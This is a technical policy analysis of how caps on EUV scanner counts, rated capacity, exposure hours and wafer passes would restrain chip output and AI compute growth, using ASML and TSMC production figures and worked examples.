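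How soon a cap binds depends on deliveries as well as improvements. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reports that ASML's planned 30% increases take into account the needs of a new customer, Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk is building in Texas. Suppose the invented fleet receives 20 new scanners in the first year, 26 in the second and 34 in the third, while output per scanner grows by 10% a year. A cap of 150 scanners would bind early in the third year. A cap on wafer passes with the same 50% headroom would bind during the second, because passes also rise with output per scanner.

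A pass cap above current output can still be useful because it sets a ceiling before the parties have an immediate reason to fight over it. It also lets them start keeping records while there is little to gain from falsifying them. But if the aim is to slow growth from the day the agreement begins, the cap has to be at or near current output, which someone must first determine.

### Counting light and dose

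An agreement could also measure use more finely than by hours or passes, for example by light-on time, the time during which EUV light reaches the wafer. The source fires in bursts. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) describes a typical burst of about 100 milliseconds, or 5,000 pulses, for each field, followed by a pause of several milliseconds while the wafer moves. At that pulse rate, the 1.4 billion pulses of the first day in Hosler's model would take just under eight hours. If the scanner processed wafers for 66% of the day, light-on time would be about half of its processing time (both figures calculated for this reference).

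A cap on light-on time would not count time spent loading, stepping or waiting with a wafer inside the machine. It also would not limit the strength of the light, so it can allow more growth in output than an ordinary hours cap. At 75 wafers per hour, each scanner in the example takes 48 seconds per wafer. Suppose 32 of these are exposure. If the 20% upgrade comes entirely from stronger light, exposure falls to 24 seconds, and the new resist cuts it to 20. The same total light-on time then covers 60% more passes. If the upgrade instead speeds up loading and stepping, only the resist shortens exposure, from 32 seconds to 28, and the cap allows 14% more passes.

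A cap on pulses would limit some of the growth from stronger light. ASML's *Our business strategy* gives a rate of 60,000 pulses per second for its latest commercial sources, and Van Gerven reports that the 1,000-watt source raises this to 100,000. Dividing power by pulse rate gives 10 millijoules per pulse for both the 600-watt and the 1,000-watt source (a calculation made for this reference). A pulse cap would therefore count all of the new source's extra light, but not the gains from a more reflective collector or a clearer pellicle, which bring more of each pulse to the wafer.

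A dose-weighted pass cap instead measures the light at the wafer, counting each pass in proportion to its dose. A pass at 30 mJ/cm² counts as one, a pass at 60 as two, and a pass at 20 as two-thirds. Lower doses therefore increase the number of passes allowed, but stronger sources, better mirrors and faster stages do not. In the 100-scanner example, the new resist reduces the dose by a sixth if the upgrade came from stronger light, which would allow 20% more passes. If the upgrade came from faster handling, the resist reduces the dose by an eighth, which would allow 14% more. An ordinary pass cap would allow no increase in either case.

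The argument for weighting passes by dose is that some passes take more work than others. Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023), in *ASML Dilemma*, argue that two low-NA passes often cost less than one High-NA pass for the same layer. Each low-NA pass prints coarser features, and the required dose rises steeply as features get smaller. At low doses, the scanner can run as fast as its stages allow. SemiWiki likewise suggests splitting patterns to get more wafers through each machine per day, although the coarser features then need shrinking after exposure.

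An ordinary pass cap would count the two cheap passes as two and the expensive High-NA pass as one, which would push chipmakers towards High-NA scanners even where these cost more. With dose weighting, two passes at 25 mJ/cm² would count as 1.7 and one High-NA pass at 70 as 2.3 (the doses are invented), which would favour the two cheap passes. If the purpose is to limit chip output rather than the light used, dose weighting has a serious weakness. Chipmakers are already trying to make resists more sensitive for commercial reasons, and each advance would allow them more passes under the same cap.

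### Combining caps

Adding a cap on rated capacity to a cap on exposure hours may not restrain output any further. Suppose the agreement freezes both for the 100-scanner fleet. The owner upgrades the scanners, keeps 83.3 of them to satisfy the rating limit, and runs them 84% of the time to use all the permitted hours. At 100 wafers per hour, they complete 61.3 million passes, a 33% increase. Output would grow by the same amount under the hours cap alone, because the owner can make up for having fewer scanners by running each one longer.

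Multiplying exposure hours by rated throughput works much better. An hour on a scanner rated at 220 wafers per hour would use 220 units of the allowance, so upgrading a scanner or running it longer would use more of the allowance. Output could then grow only if scanners ran faster relative to their ratings. In the example, that growth would be 11%, the part that comes from the new resist. This cap comes closer to a cap on wafer passes than any single limit on equipment or time, and it doesn't require counting wafers. Fabs with unusually high or low doses could still gain or lose from the way ASML sets its ratings.

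A pass cap doesn't limit the capacity to produce more, which is the weakness Scher and colleagues saw in limits on chips alone. After all the improvements, the owner in the example needs only 62 scanners to run the permitted 46.0 million passes. If the agreement collapsed, the owner could raise output by 62% by also using the other 38, without buying any more. A pass cap alone would also let the owner buy another 50 scanners before the collapse, in which case output could rise by 143%.

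Adding a limit on equipment would reduce this reserve. If the fleet's rated capacity were also frozen, the owner could keep 83.3 upgraded scanners, and the possible jump in output would fall to 35%. Capping the number of scanners at 100 instead would hold the jump at 62% in this example, but further upgrades would increase it. The pass cap would control production while the agreement lasted, and the rated-capacity cap would limit how much a party could raise production after leaving. Parties would have to make a second set of declarations, including an up-to-date rating for every scanner.

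## What production records show about output per scanner

The 100-scanner fleet was an invention, but ASML and its largest EUV customer have published figures from real fleets. These cover 2019 to early 2023, when output per scanner roughly doubled. For later years, the public record contains much more about how fast scanners can run than about how much they print. (The growth factors, daily averages and hypothetical cases below are calculations made for this reference, unless the text credits them to a source.)

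### TSMC's first years with EUV

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC owns more than half of the world's EUV scanners and began making chips with them in 2019. TSMC said that in 2023 it had ten times as many scanners as in 2019, printed 30 times as many EUV wafers and got twice as many wafers per day from each scanner (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*).

Ten times as many scanners, each with twice the daily output, would produce 20 times as many wafers, which leaves a factor of 1.5 in the reported growth unexplained. Rounding could account for part of it. If the true multiples were 10.4 and 2.4, for example, output would have grown 25-fold. TSMC may also have been in EUV production for only part of 2019. Eight months of production in 2019 against twelve in 2023 would account for the full factor of 1.5.

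Alternatively, the scanner count may include machines not yet in production. Shilov's table labels the count "Cumulative Tools", and Cutress (2020), in *TSMC*, reports that a scanner could take up to six months to install and calibrate. The totals would agree if the daily figure covered only working scanners, and if two-thirds of TSMC's scanners were working in 2019 and all of them in 2023.

Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* puts TSMC's fleet at 130 scanners in mid-2024. If its 2019 fleet was a tenth of that size, it had 13. TSMC held 42% of the world's scanners in 2019, so the world total at the time of its count would have been 31. ASML had shipped that many of its production models by the end of March 2019, and 53 by the end of December. The 2019 count therefore seems to leave out most of that year's deliveries, which makes part-year production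 the likelier explanation.

The gap would be wider if "wafers" meant finished wafers instead of passes. TSMC's newer processes use EUV for more layers, so 30 times as many finished wafers would have needed more than 30 times as many passes.

Even by the smaller of its two growth figures, TSMC could have doubled its output by 2023 under an agreement that froze its scanner count in 2019 but let it replace old machines. A cap on rated capacity would have prevented some of this growth. Maas and colleagues list ratings of 112 wafers per hour for the NXE:3400B, 135 for the NXE:3400C and 160 for the NXE:3600D. Replacing a fleet of NXE:3400Bs entirely with NXE:3600Ds would have raised its rated throughput by 43%, so at least another 40% increase on top of that must have come from changes that ratings don't measure.

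TSMC's own explanation fits this. The company told its technology symposium that it had optimized the dose and the resist, and that its in-house pellicles last four times as long as commercial ones and have one-eightieth as many defects. Tom's Hardware also credits predictive maintenance and better scheduling, but its account of how TSMC achieved the gains is largely speculation.

### ASML's count of exposed wafers

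Maas and colleagues at ASML presented totals for all customers at a conference in 2023. EUV scanners had exposed 4 million wafers by the end of 2018, 10 million by the end of 2019, 26 million by the end of 2020, 59 million by the end of 2021 and 111 million by the end of 2022. On the same chart, ASML's cumulative shipments were 53 scanners at the end of 2019, 85 at the end of 2020, 127 at the end of 2021 and 181 at the end of 2022.

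Dividing each year's new wafers by the average number of shipped scanners gives a daily output per machine. The last column of the table assumes that each scanner starts printing six months after ASML ships it. (For 2019, that column also relies on the quarterly shipments that Cutress lists for 2018.)

| Period | New wafer passes | Average number of shipped scanners | Passes per shipped scanner per day | Passes per working scanner per day, with a six-month delay |
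|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 million | 40 | 410 | 610 |
| 2020 | 16 million | 69 | 630 | 870 |
| 2021 | 33 million | 106 | 850 | 1,100 |
| 2022 | 52 million | 154 | 925 | 1,130 |
| First quarter of 2023 | 13 million | 186 | 780 | 920 |

The chart's scanner count covers shipments of the NXE:3400B, NXE:3400C and NXE:3600D, but its wafer total covers everything "exposed on EUV", which may include wafers from older models. If so, the output per scanner is slightly too high, particularly in 2019.

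The label is also unclear about whether a wafer counts once or every time it returns for another exposure, but it almost certainly counts every time. If the 52 million wafers of 2022 were finished wafers with five EUV layers each, they would have needed 260 million passes. All 181 scanners running nonstop for a year at the rated speed of the NXE:3600D could have completed only 254 million.

From 2019 to 2022, output per shipped scanner grew by a factor of about 2.3, or 1.9 with the six-month delay. This agrees well with TSMC's doubling, but the results are not independent because TSMC ran about half of the machines. Annual passes grew almost ninefold while the number of shipped scanners grew by a factor of 3.4. Counting machines to monitor EUV capacity would have missed more than half of the increase.

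But growth in output per scanner was already slowing, from 54% in 2020 to 35% in 2021 and 8% in 2022. Much of the early increase probably came from fabs learning to use an unfamiliar machine. A cap that started today would apply to a more mature fleet, so the 2019–2022 figures are a poor guide to how fast its output per scanner would grow.

### Why the average was a quarter of the rating

At 160 wafers per hour, an NXE:3600D would expose 3,840 wafers in a day. The average shipped scanner in 2022 exposed 925, or 24% of that.

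Some of the scanners were not working yet. ASML shipped 54 scanners in 2022 alone, and Cutress describes machines that sat in fabs waiting for installation. Allowing for the six-month delay, the average rises to about 1,130 passes per working scanner, or 29% of the NXE:3600D's rating.

Many of the working scanners were also older and slower. The NXE:3400B's rating comes to about 2,700 wafers a day and the NXE:3400C's to 3,240. If the working fleet had an average rating of 140 wafers per hour, or 3,360 a day, it achieved about a third of its rated output.

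Downtime and idle time explain much of the remaining gap. Under Hosler's assumptions, a scanner processes wafers 66% of the time, or just under 16 hours a day. At 140 wafers per hour, it would still print 2,200 wafers a day, about twice the real figure, so the actual speed must have been about half the rated speed, or 72 wafers per hour. That is plausible for layers that need a high dose. By the earlier estimate, an NXE:3400C would print about 83 wafers per hour at 60 mJ/cm², and pellicles and dirty collectors would slow it further.

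The best machines came much closer to their rating. In February 2022 an NXE:3600D exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day for the first time, about 78% of the rated maximum. In June one averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week, about 76% of the maximum. Maas and colleagues give no dose for either record, so both may come from layers that need little light.

A cap on rated capacity would therefore limit output only loosely, even without upgrades. One fleet could print several times as many wafers as another with the same total rating, even if both operators reported their machines accurately.

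### Idle scanners in early 2023

In the first quarter of 2023, customers exposed 13 million wafers, the same as the quarterly average for 2022, but they had 20% more scanners. Output per shipped scanner therefore fell from 925 passes a day to about 780.

The most likely cause of the fall is lower utilization, because the chip industry was in a slump and memory makers in particular were cutting production. Downtime for upgrades may have added to it. Rounding doesn't explain the fall. ASML gives its totals to the nearest million, so the true figure for the quarter could be as high as 14 million, but output per scanner would still have been only about 840 a day. Slow installation doesn't explain it either, since with the six-month delay the fall is slightly larger, from 1,130 to 920.

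Neither a scanner count nor total rated capacity would have shown this change, because both rose as ASML shipped nine more scanners during the quarter. If an agreement had frozen the fleet at the 190 scanners shipped by the end of March, their owners could still have exposed 64 million wafers a year, 23% more than at the time, by returning to the 2022 rate without upgrading anything.

A cap on passes has the opposite problem, because setting it at actual output during a slump would prevent chipmakers from using machines they had already paid for. Chipmakers would push for a baseline from a busy year, while a government that wanted a tight cap would push for a quiet one. Several years of records would help settle that argument, but the public records cover only a short period.

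### What a fleet average leaves out

Output varied widely between machines. In 2022, 51 scanners exposed more than half a million wafers each, up from 15 scanners in 2021 and one in 2020. Those 51 exposed at least 25.5 million wafers, about half of the world total, although they were 28% of the 181 scanners shipped by the end of the year. If all 181 had exposed half a million wafers each, output would have been 90.5 million, 74% higher than it was. Part of that increase would have come from finishing the installation of new machines.

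Output per scanner also varies by owner. Cutress reports TSMC's estimate that in 2020 it had about 50% of the installed EUV scanners but had printed about 60% of all EUV wafers to date. Its scanners had therefore averaged 50% more wafers than those of other owners. Some of the other scanners were probably still in testing, including those of the US chipmaker Intel, which had no EUV process in production. If a cap counted scanners, a country whose quota went to an experienced manufacturer would get more wafers per scanner than one whose quota went to a newcomer.

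An average calculated from a world total also does not distinguish slow scanners from idle ones, which would require scanner logs. The estimate of 72 wafers per hour depends on the assumption that working scanners processed wafers for 66% of the day. The average would be 59 wafers per hour if they did so for 80% of the day, and 94 if they did so for 50%. Chen's estimate for SK hynix has the same limitation.

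The series also doesn't separate passes for memory from passes for processors, or production passes from those that engineers ran while developing a process.

ASML appears not to have published a later total for its low-NA scanners. More recent figures cover the small High-NA fleet, which has exposed more than 1.35 million wafers, according to TrendForce (2026). Negotiators setting a pass cap now would need current data from chipmakers or ASML, because the old averages leave too wide a range. A hypothetical fleet of 300 scanners, each averaging 925 passes a day, would make 101 million passes a year. If each scanner instead made 500,000 passes a year, a level the busiest ones exceeded in 2022, the total would be 150 million.

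### One scanner, several ratings

Since 2023, ASML has published plenty of information about rated speed. Its low-NA ratings, with the projections that Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives for later models, are as follows:

| Model | Period | Rated throughput, wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | Introduced around 2021 | 160 |
| NXE:3800E | Shipping since March 2024 | 195, then 220, now 230 |
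| NXE:3800F | Expected 2027–2028 | 260 |
| NXE:4200G | Expected 2030–2031 | 300 |
| NXE:4200H | Expected 2032–2033 | 330 |
| NXE:4600 | Research stage | 400 or more |

The NXE:3800E has had three ratings in little more than two years. The first machines were rated at 195 wafers per hour. In the first half of 2025, ASML completed "a large number of field upgrades" to 220, according to its *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025), and new machines began shipping at that speed. In April 2026, ASML announced that it had raised the rating to 230. It also raised the planned rating of the NXE:3800F from 250 to 260 before delivering any.

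Maas and colleagues had shown part of this sequence in advance. Their slides show the NXE:3800E entering service in a 400-watt configuration, although its source had already produced more than 500 watts in tests. A customer could thus receive a scanner and have it upgraded to full speed later. ASML reports that NXE:3800E field upgrades moved "a substantial portion" of its 2025 EUV revenue from system sales to its installed-base business.

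A register of ratings would go out of date quickly if it used only delivery documents. Suppose a chipmaker received 50 NXE:3800Es in 2024 and registered them at 195 wafers per hour each, for a total of 9,750. After upgrades to 230 each, the total would be 11,500. The unregistered 1,750 wafers per hour is equivalent to about nine more scanners at the original speed.

Upgrades can also make older scanners faster. The 2023 slides list upgrade packages of 137, 145 and 160 wafers per hour, the highest of which matches the rating of a new NXE:3600D. In July 2026 Fouquet said that ASML was developing upgrades for every version of its low-NA scanners and that customers were asking for more of them sooner, according to Statementdog's transcript of the company's call with analysts, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML plans further upgrade products for 2027 and 2028.

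On the same call, an analyst asked how customers chose between upgrading an existing scanner and buying a new one. Fouquet said they wanted as much of both as possible. New scanners mostly go to the newest processes, while many upgrades go to the lines that make earlier generations of chip. An agreement that stopped deliveries but permitted upgrades would therefore let output grow on those older lines. ASML reports that AI is driving heavy demand for the 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre processes they run.

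ASML's revenue suggests that upgrades sped up in 2026. Its installed-base business, which includes service as well as upgrades, brought in €2.5 billion in the first quarter, €2.8 billion in the second and €3.29 billion in the third. The nine-month total of about €8.6 billion was already more than the €8.2 billion for all of 2025. ASML attributes the second quarter's result, which was €300 million above its forecast, to customers seeking higher productivity. Fouquet said in trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) that upgrades were surprisingly strong again in the third quarter.

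These totals still include DUV machines and maintenance, and ASML does not publish how many scanners it has upgraded or by how much. The figures are good evidence that ratings are changing across the installed base, but a cap on rated capacity would need each machine's upgrade record.

Some governments already limit increases in scanner speed. Tom's Hardware reports that servicing restrictions prohibit ASML from raising the throughput of machines installed in China by more than 1%. Those machines use DUV light, since ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to China. The rule is a useful precedent for EUV because it requires someone to know a machine's throughput before and after each service visit.

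### More capacity from the same number of deliveries

New scanners are getting faster as well as more numerous. AllMind AI's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) records that ASML expected its advanced customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of systems. As expected, low-NA sales rose by only two machines, so under a quota on the number of deliveries, the two years would have looked almost the same.

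The gap will continue in 2027. Dassen told analysts that the planned 30% increase in low-NA shipments would add about 45% more wafer capacity, according to Statementdog. The average new scanner would therefore be about 12% faster. ASML expects to have sold almost all of its remaining NXE:3600Ds by the end of 2026, so most 2027 machines will be NXE:3800Es, with some NXE:3800Fs. The 45% figure excludes upgrades to installed machines, which would add more capacity.

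### The 1,000-watt source

The largest planned increase in speed depends on the 1,000-watt light source that ASML demonstrated early in 2026. According to ASML, Fouquet said in April that the source would allow a low-NA scanner to run at 330 wafers per hour in 2031. Heise online projected 2030, and Tom's Hardware places the first model with that rating in 2032 or 2033.

If a chipmaker with 100 NXE:3600Ds eventually replaced each with a machine rated at 330 wafers per hour, its scanner count would stay at 100, but its total rated capacity would more than double, from 16,000 to 33,000 wafers per hour. A cap on rated capacity set at the original 16,000 would allow only 48 of the new machines.

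The advantage of a rated-capacity cap over a cap on scanner count depends on how much of the growth in output per scanner comes from higher ratings. From 2019 to 2022, when fabs were still learning to keep their scanners busy, a large part of that growth came from other sources. Over the next decade, rising ratings could contribute more, and a rated-capacity cap would then restrain growth much better than it would have in the early years. Public records don't show whether this shift has begun, because they include no wafer-pass totals to compare with the higher ratings since 2023.

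ASML's 2023 slides projected shipments of 90 low-NA scanners a year by 2025 or 2026, but ASML sold 44 in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026. If negotiators set a cap above current output to allow for planned growth, the cap could therefore stay above actual output for years longer than they intended.

The same slides gave the High-NA EXE:5200B a planned throughput of 220 wafers per hour, while its rating today is 175. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is lost speed, because Tom's Hardware gives today's figure for a dose of 50 mJ/cm² and the slides state no dose for the older one. The rating drops to 135 when the scanner has to stitch together two of its smaller fields to print a large chip. An agreement that counted High-NA scanners in the same total as low-NA machines rated at 30 mJ/cm² would have to fix both the dose and the field layout, then re-rate one of the two families.

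## How much AI compute a wafer pass yields

In the 100-scanner example, a cap on wafer passes was the only one of the four that held output at its starting level. But output there meant passes, and an AI agreement would aim to limit computing power. Chipmakers can get more computing power from each pass, so AI compute can grow even while the number of passes stays fixed. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless the text credits them to a source.)

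### Two million passes for a gigawatt

AI companies usually state the size of their data centres in gigawatts of electrical power. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, converted gigawatts into wafer passes in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He calculated that one gigawatt of Rubin, the generation of AI processors that Nvidia planned to release late in 2026, needs about 55,000 wafers made on a 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on a 5-nanometre process and 170,000 memory wafers.

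A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, 20 of which use EUV, so the 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total for all three kinds of wafer at roughly 2 million but does not break down the other 900,000. If the 5-nanometre wafers also took 20 passes each, they would account for 120,000, leaving 780,000, or 4.6 per memory wafer. That fits Chen's report that SK hynix has gone from four EUV layers in one generation of memory to five in the next. On this estimate, memory accounts for almost 40% of the passes needed for a gigawatt, and a cap that covered only processor fabs would miss those passes.

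Patel assumes that a scanner processes 75 wafers per hour and is up 90% of the time. At that rate, a scanner makes about 591,000 passes a year, so making 2 million passes in a year takes 3.4 scanners, which he rounds to 3.5. Those scanners can supply another gigawatt of chips every year.

The EUV scanners needed to supply a gigawatt of data-centre capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the capacity itself costs about $50 billion. Each pass supports about $25,000 of data-centre spending. If a cap made passes scarce, removing even one pass from each wafer would be worth a great deal to a chipmaker.

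### How many scanners that takes

The number of scanners needed per gigawatt depends heavily on their assumed speed. At the NXE:3800E's rated 230 wafers per hour, with the same uptime, 1.1 scanners would be enough.

An older estimate from Patel's own firm, SemiAnalysis, implies lower throughput per scanner. In that estimate, a fab with 10 EUV scanners could make only about 15,000 3-nanometre wafers a month. At 20 passes per wafer, each scanner would make 360,000 passes a year, and a gigawatt of Rubin chips would take 5.6 scanners. Scanners then had weaker light sources, and the process may have used more EUV layers, which would narrow the gap between the two estimates. The table compares these estimates with the production data from 2022 and with Chen's slowest reading of the SK hynix order.

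| Basis | Passes per scanner per year | Scanners per gigawatt of Rubin a year |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E at its rated speed, 90% uptime | 1,813,000 | 1.1 |
| Patel: 75 wafers per hour, 90% uptime | 591,000 | 3.4 |
| The 51 busiest scanners in 2022 | More than 500,000 | Less than 4 |
| Average working scanner in 2022 | 412,000 | 4.8 |
| SemiAnalysis: older estimate for 3 nanometres | 360,000 | 5.6 |
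| Chen: 833 passes a day | 304,000 | 6.6 |

Wafer production in 2025 also suggests that the average scanner does less than Patel assumes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on AI chip components estimates wafer production from TSMC's revenue. Its quarterly figures add up to about 3.8 million 3- and 5-nanometre wafers worldwide in 2025. Even at 20 passes each, these would have needed only 77 million passes. Patel puts the world's fleet in early 2026 at 250 to 300 scanners, and 250 of them would make 148 million passes a year at his rate. Memory could account for the difference only if about 14 million memory wafers took five passes each. More likely, many scanners ran slowly, stood idle or were still being installed.

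Long-range forecasts depend on the choice of rate. Patel expects about 700 scanners by the end of the decade. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, they could supply 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they printed nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants one gigawatt a week, about a quarter of that. Patel leaves out future gains in scanner speed for simplicity. At the rated speed of today's NXE:3800E, the same 700 scanners could supply about 630 gigawatts a year.

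Negotiators who cap passes would not have to settle this question. At 2 million passes per gigawatt, 100 million passes are enough for 50 gigawatts of Rubin, regardless of how many scanners perform them. This conversion holds only for Rubin, and only while the number of passes per wafer stays the same.

### Better yields and better designs

A die is the piece of silicon that carries one chip's circuits. Rearranging the formula that Epoch AI uses to estimate wafer consumption gives the compute from each pass on a processor wafer:

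compute per pass = dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield × compute per die / EUV passes per wafer

The largest AI dies measure about 800 square millimetres, and about 62 fit on a wafer. Epoch AI puts die yields on advanced processes at 50–85%, with large dies at the lower end. A wafer therefore gives 31 to 53 working dies, or 1.5 to 2.6 for each of its 20 passes. A fab that moved from the bottom of that range to the top would make 70% more chips with the same number of passes. Packaging, which joins the dies to their memory, has less room to improve because established methods already succeed 95–99% of the time.

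Design can matter more than yield. Nvidia made its Hopper and Blackwell processors on the same family of 5-nanometre processes, so comparing them largely removes the effect of the process. Patel puts the two-die Blackwell at 1,000 to 2,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The single-die Hopper H100 performs 989 trillion. By that measure, a Blackwell die is at best about as fast as a Hopper die.

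The difference is far larger in use. Patel says Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as Hopper at running the large Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens (pieces of text) per second. He attributes much of the gap to faster connections between chips and memory bandwidth. If the figure is per processor, each of Blackwell's two dies does about ten times as much work as a Hopper die. The gain per pass is smaller when the passes needed to make memory are counted, because a Blackwell B200 has 192 gigabytes and an H100 has 80.

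A cap on passes could therefore hold AI compute almost steady in H100-equivalents while the useful work from each processor pass grew severalfold. Nvidia is also designing for lower precision, with Rubin aimed mainly at 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic, so a measure based on 16-bit speed will miss more of the growth over time.

An AI chip with ordinary memory would also need fewer memory passes, because high-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit, according to The Decoder. But Patel thinks the chip's processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. One stack of Rubin's high-bandwidth memory transfers about 2.5 terabytes per second, while ordinary memory along the same stretch of the chip's edge transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes per second.

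Stacking memory cells vertically looks more promising. Patel expects this technology, called 3D DRAM, by the end of the decade or early in the next one, and says it would greatly increase the bits produced per EUV pass. If it halved the memory passes for a gigawatt of Rubin, the total would fall from 2 million passes to 1.61 million, and a fixed cap on passes would allow 24% more gigawatts.

### Passes taken from phones

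A chipmaker can also switch wafer passes from phone and PC chips to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre processor output in 2025, though the figure in its methodology is about 10%. If a pass cap had frozen production at that year's level, AI processor output could in principle still have grown eight- to tenfold by displacing the rest of that output.

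Other shortages would have slowed that growth. The same four companies already consumed more than 90% of high-bandwidth memory by value and most of the advanced packaging. Fabs can't easily relieve the memory shortage by reassigning processor lines, because converting one to memory takes a long time, according to Patel. But packaging capacity roughly doubled during 2025, and a cap on wafer passes wouldn't prevent it from doubling again.

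TSMC's 3-nanometre production is already shifting from phones to AI. Smartphones and PCs were the main early uses of the process, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. In a post that PulseAugur reproduces, the firm estimates that AI will take about 60% of these wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That increase would raise AI output by 43% even if TSMC made no more wafers.

TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) puts TSMC's 3nm capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month. If 60% of those wafers went to AI, and all of that share to Rubin, they would be enough for 21 to 23 gigawatts a year. If AI's share were 86%, they would be enough for 30 to 33 gigawatts.

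This kind of growth has a limit, however. Once AI has 86% of a process's capacity, taking the rest would give it only 16% more. A pass cap that begins after the shift would therefore restrain AI compute better than one that began in 2025, at least on the 3-nanometre lines. It would also take less from phone makers, who would already have lost most of their wafers. Patel expects annual smartphone sales, once 1.4 billion, to fall to 500 or 600 million in 2027 because of the memory shortage.

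### Layers printed without EUV

Chipmakers can also save passes by printing fewer layers with EUV, which is easier to do for memory. Chen notes that only about ten layers of a memory chip are too fine for a single DUV exposure, and fabs could print these with DUV multiple patterning. If the memory in a gigawatt of Rubin used no EUV, the gigawatt would take 1.22 million passes instead of 2 million. The same cap would then allow 64% more gigawatts of Rubin, provided memory makers could still fit as many bits on each wafer.

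Processors made entirely with DUV would not count towards an EUV cap. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dylan Patel, he asked why the industry couldn't return to 7-nanometre chips, guessing that capacity for them was about the same as for 3-nanometre ones. Dylan Patel answered that the industry might do so if compute became valuable enough to justify the higher costs and power use.

He also argued that comparisons of processor speed make old chips look better than they are. A large model runs on many chips at once, 160 in DeepSeek's production system. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second within a chip, about one terabyte per second between neighbouring chips and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller circuits keep more of the work on one chip. New designs for 7 nanometres could recover only part of the difference.

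New equipment can also make some double patterning unnecessary. Applied Materials, an American chip equipment maker, sells a machine called Sculpta that reshapes a pattern after the scanner prints it. The company says one exposure followed by Sculpta matches the result of double patterning, according to SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved*. Using this method on two layers that now need double patterning would cut a 20-pass wafer to 18 passes, so a fixed number of passes would cover 11% more wafers.

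Sculpta is not a lithography machine, so limits on scanners would not cover it. Negotiators could monitor it separately, but they would then have to monitor every other tool that reduces the number of exposures.

### High-NA scanners and half-size fields

High-NA scanners can save passes in the same way. If a wafer needs 20 low-NA passes, including six for two triple-patterned layers, High-NA scanners could print those two layers in one pass each. The wafer would then need 16 passes, and the same cap would allow 25% more wafers.

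Ten high-NA scanners were running at four customers by September 2026, according to Bits&Chips. High-NA scanners have exposed about 1.35 million wafers in total, less than 3% of the number that low-NA scanners exposed in 2022 alone.

Intel has done most of the High-NA work. ASML (2026) reports that Intel has processed more than a million wafers on High-NA machines, including test and research wafers. An agreement would have to specify whether these count towards the cap. Exempting them would favour a chipmaker with a large research programme, but counting them would penalize it for testing new equipment.

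The smaller High-NA field, 26 by 16.5 millimetres (429 square millimetres), is a particular problem for AI. The largest Nvidia and Google processors are nearly twice that size, as The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* points out. To print one, a fab has to split its pattern between two masks and align the two halves on the wafer. HotHardware's *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck* says this reduces throughput and can introduce alignment errors.

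Designers can avoid this stitching by arranging the chip to fit the smaller field. For example, they could replace an 800-square-millimetre die with two of 400 and join them in the package. Smaller dies usually have higher yields, so the change could increase the compute from each pass, although the chip loses some speed wherever data crosses between the dies.

The two masks of a stitched layer each expose half of the wafer's area, so together they make one wafer pass by the definition used here. If the agreement instead counted every change of mask as a new pass, a stitched layer would count as two, and AI processors that need stitching would use up the cap faster than phone chips that fit in one field.

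### Larger masks

In September 2026, ASML and TSMC announced a plan to remove the need for stitching. Today's masks are six inches square. Tom's Hardware's *Intel has championed High-NA EUV chipmaking tools, but costs and other limitations* describes a 6-by-12-inch mask that holds two half-field patterns side by side. With this mask and suitable optics, a High-NA scanner could expose a full-size field in one scan, as low-NA machines do.

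According to TSMC (2026), the companies aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and production-ready scanners by 2033. TSMC plans to start using High-NA in high-volume production in 2030, with current masks, and expects to use it for more layers in later processes.

Marco Pieters, ASML's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the larger masks would raise the productivity of these scanners by 40%, provided the whole industry adopts them. Mask makers, inspection companies and fabs would need new equipment. A 40% gain would raise the EXE:5200B's throughput from its rated 175 wafers per hour to 245, or from the 135 it reaches when stitching to 189.

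Other improvements should arrive sooner. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) gives a roadmap in which throughput rises from 135 to 180 wafers per hour by the end of the decade with current masks.

Like other gains in speed, these would raise output under a cap on scanner count but not under a pass cap. The exception is a pass cap that counts every change of mask, because switching to the larger mask would then halve the count for a stitched layer without changing what the scanner printed.

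### Weighting passes by scanner, area or product

These gains can add up. Suppose a cap allows 100 million passes a year and AI uses 60 million of them, enough for 30 gigawatts of Rubin. If AI's share rises to 86 million, its capacity reaches 43 gigawatts. Raising processor yields from 70% to 80% brings it to 46.5 gigawatts. If High-NA scanners then replace double patterning on two layers of each 3-nanometre wafer, it reaches 49 gigawatts. AI capacity would have grown by 64% with no increase in total passes. Negotiators could try to limit this growth by giving some passes more weight than others.

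| Weight | Growth it would limit | Growth it would still allow | What a fab has to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | More passes | All gains in compute per pass | Number of passes |
| Scanner type | Savings from High-NA | Yield, design, displacement of phones | Passes by scanner model |
| Exposed area | Almost none beyond an unweighted cap | All gains in compute per pass | Passes and the area exposed in each |
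| Product | Displacement of phones | Yield, design, savings from High-NA | Passes by type of chip |

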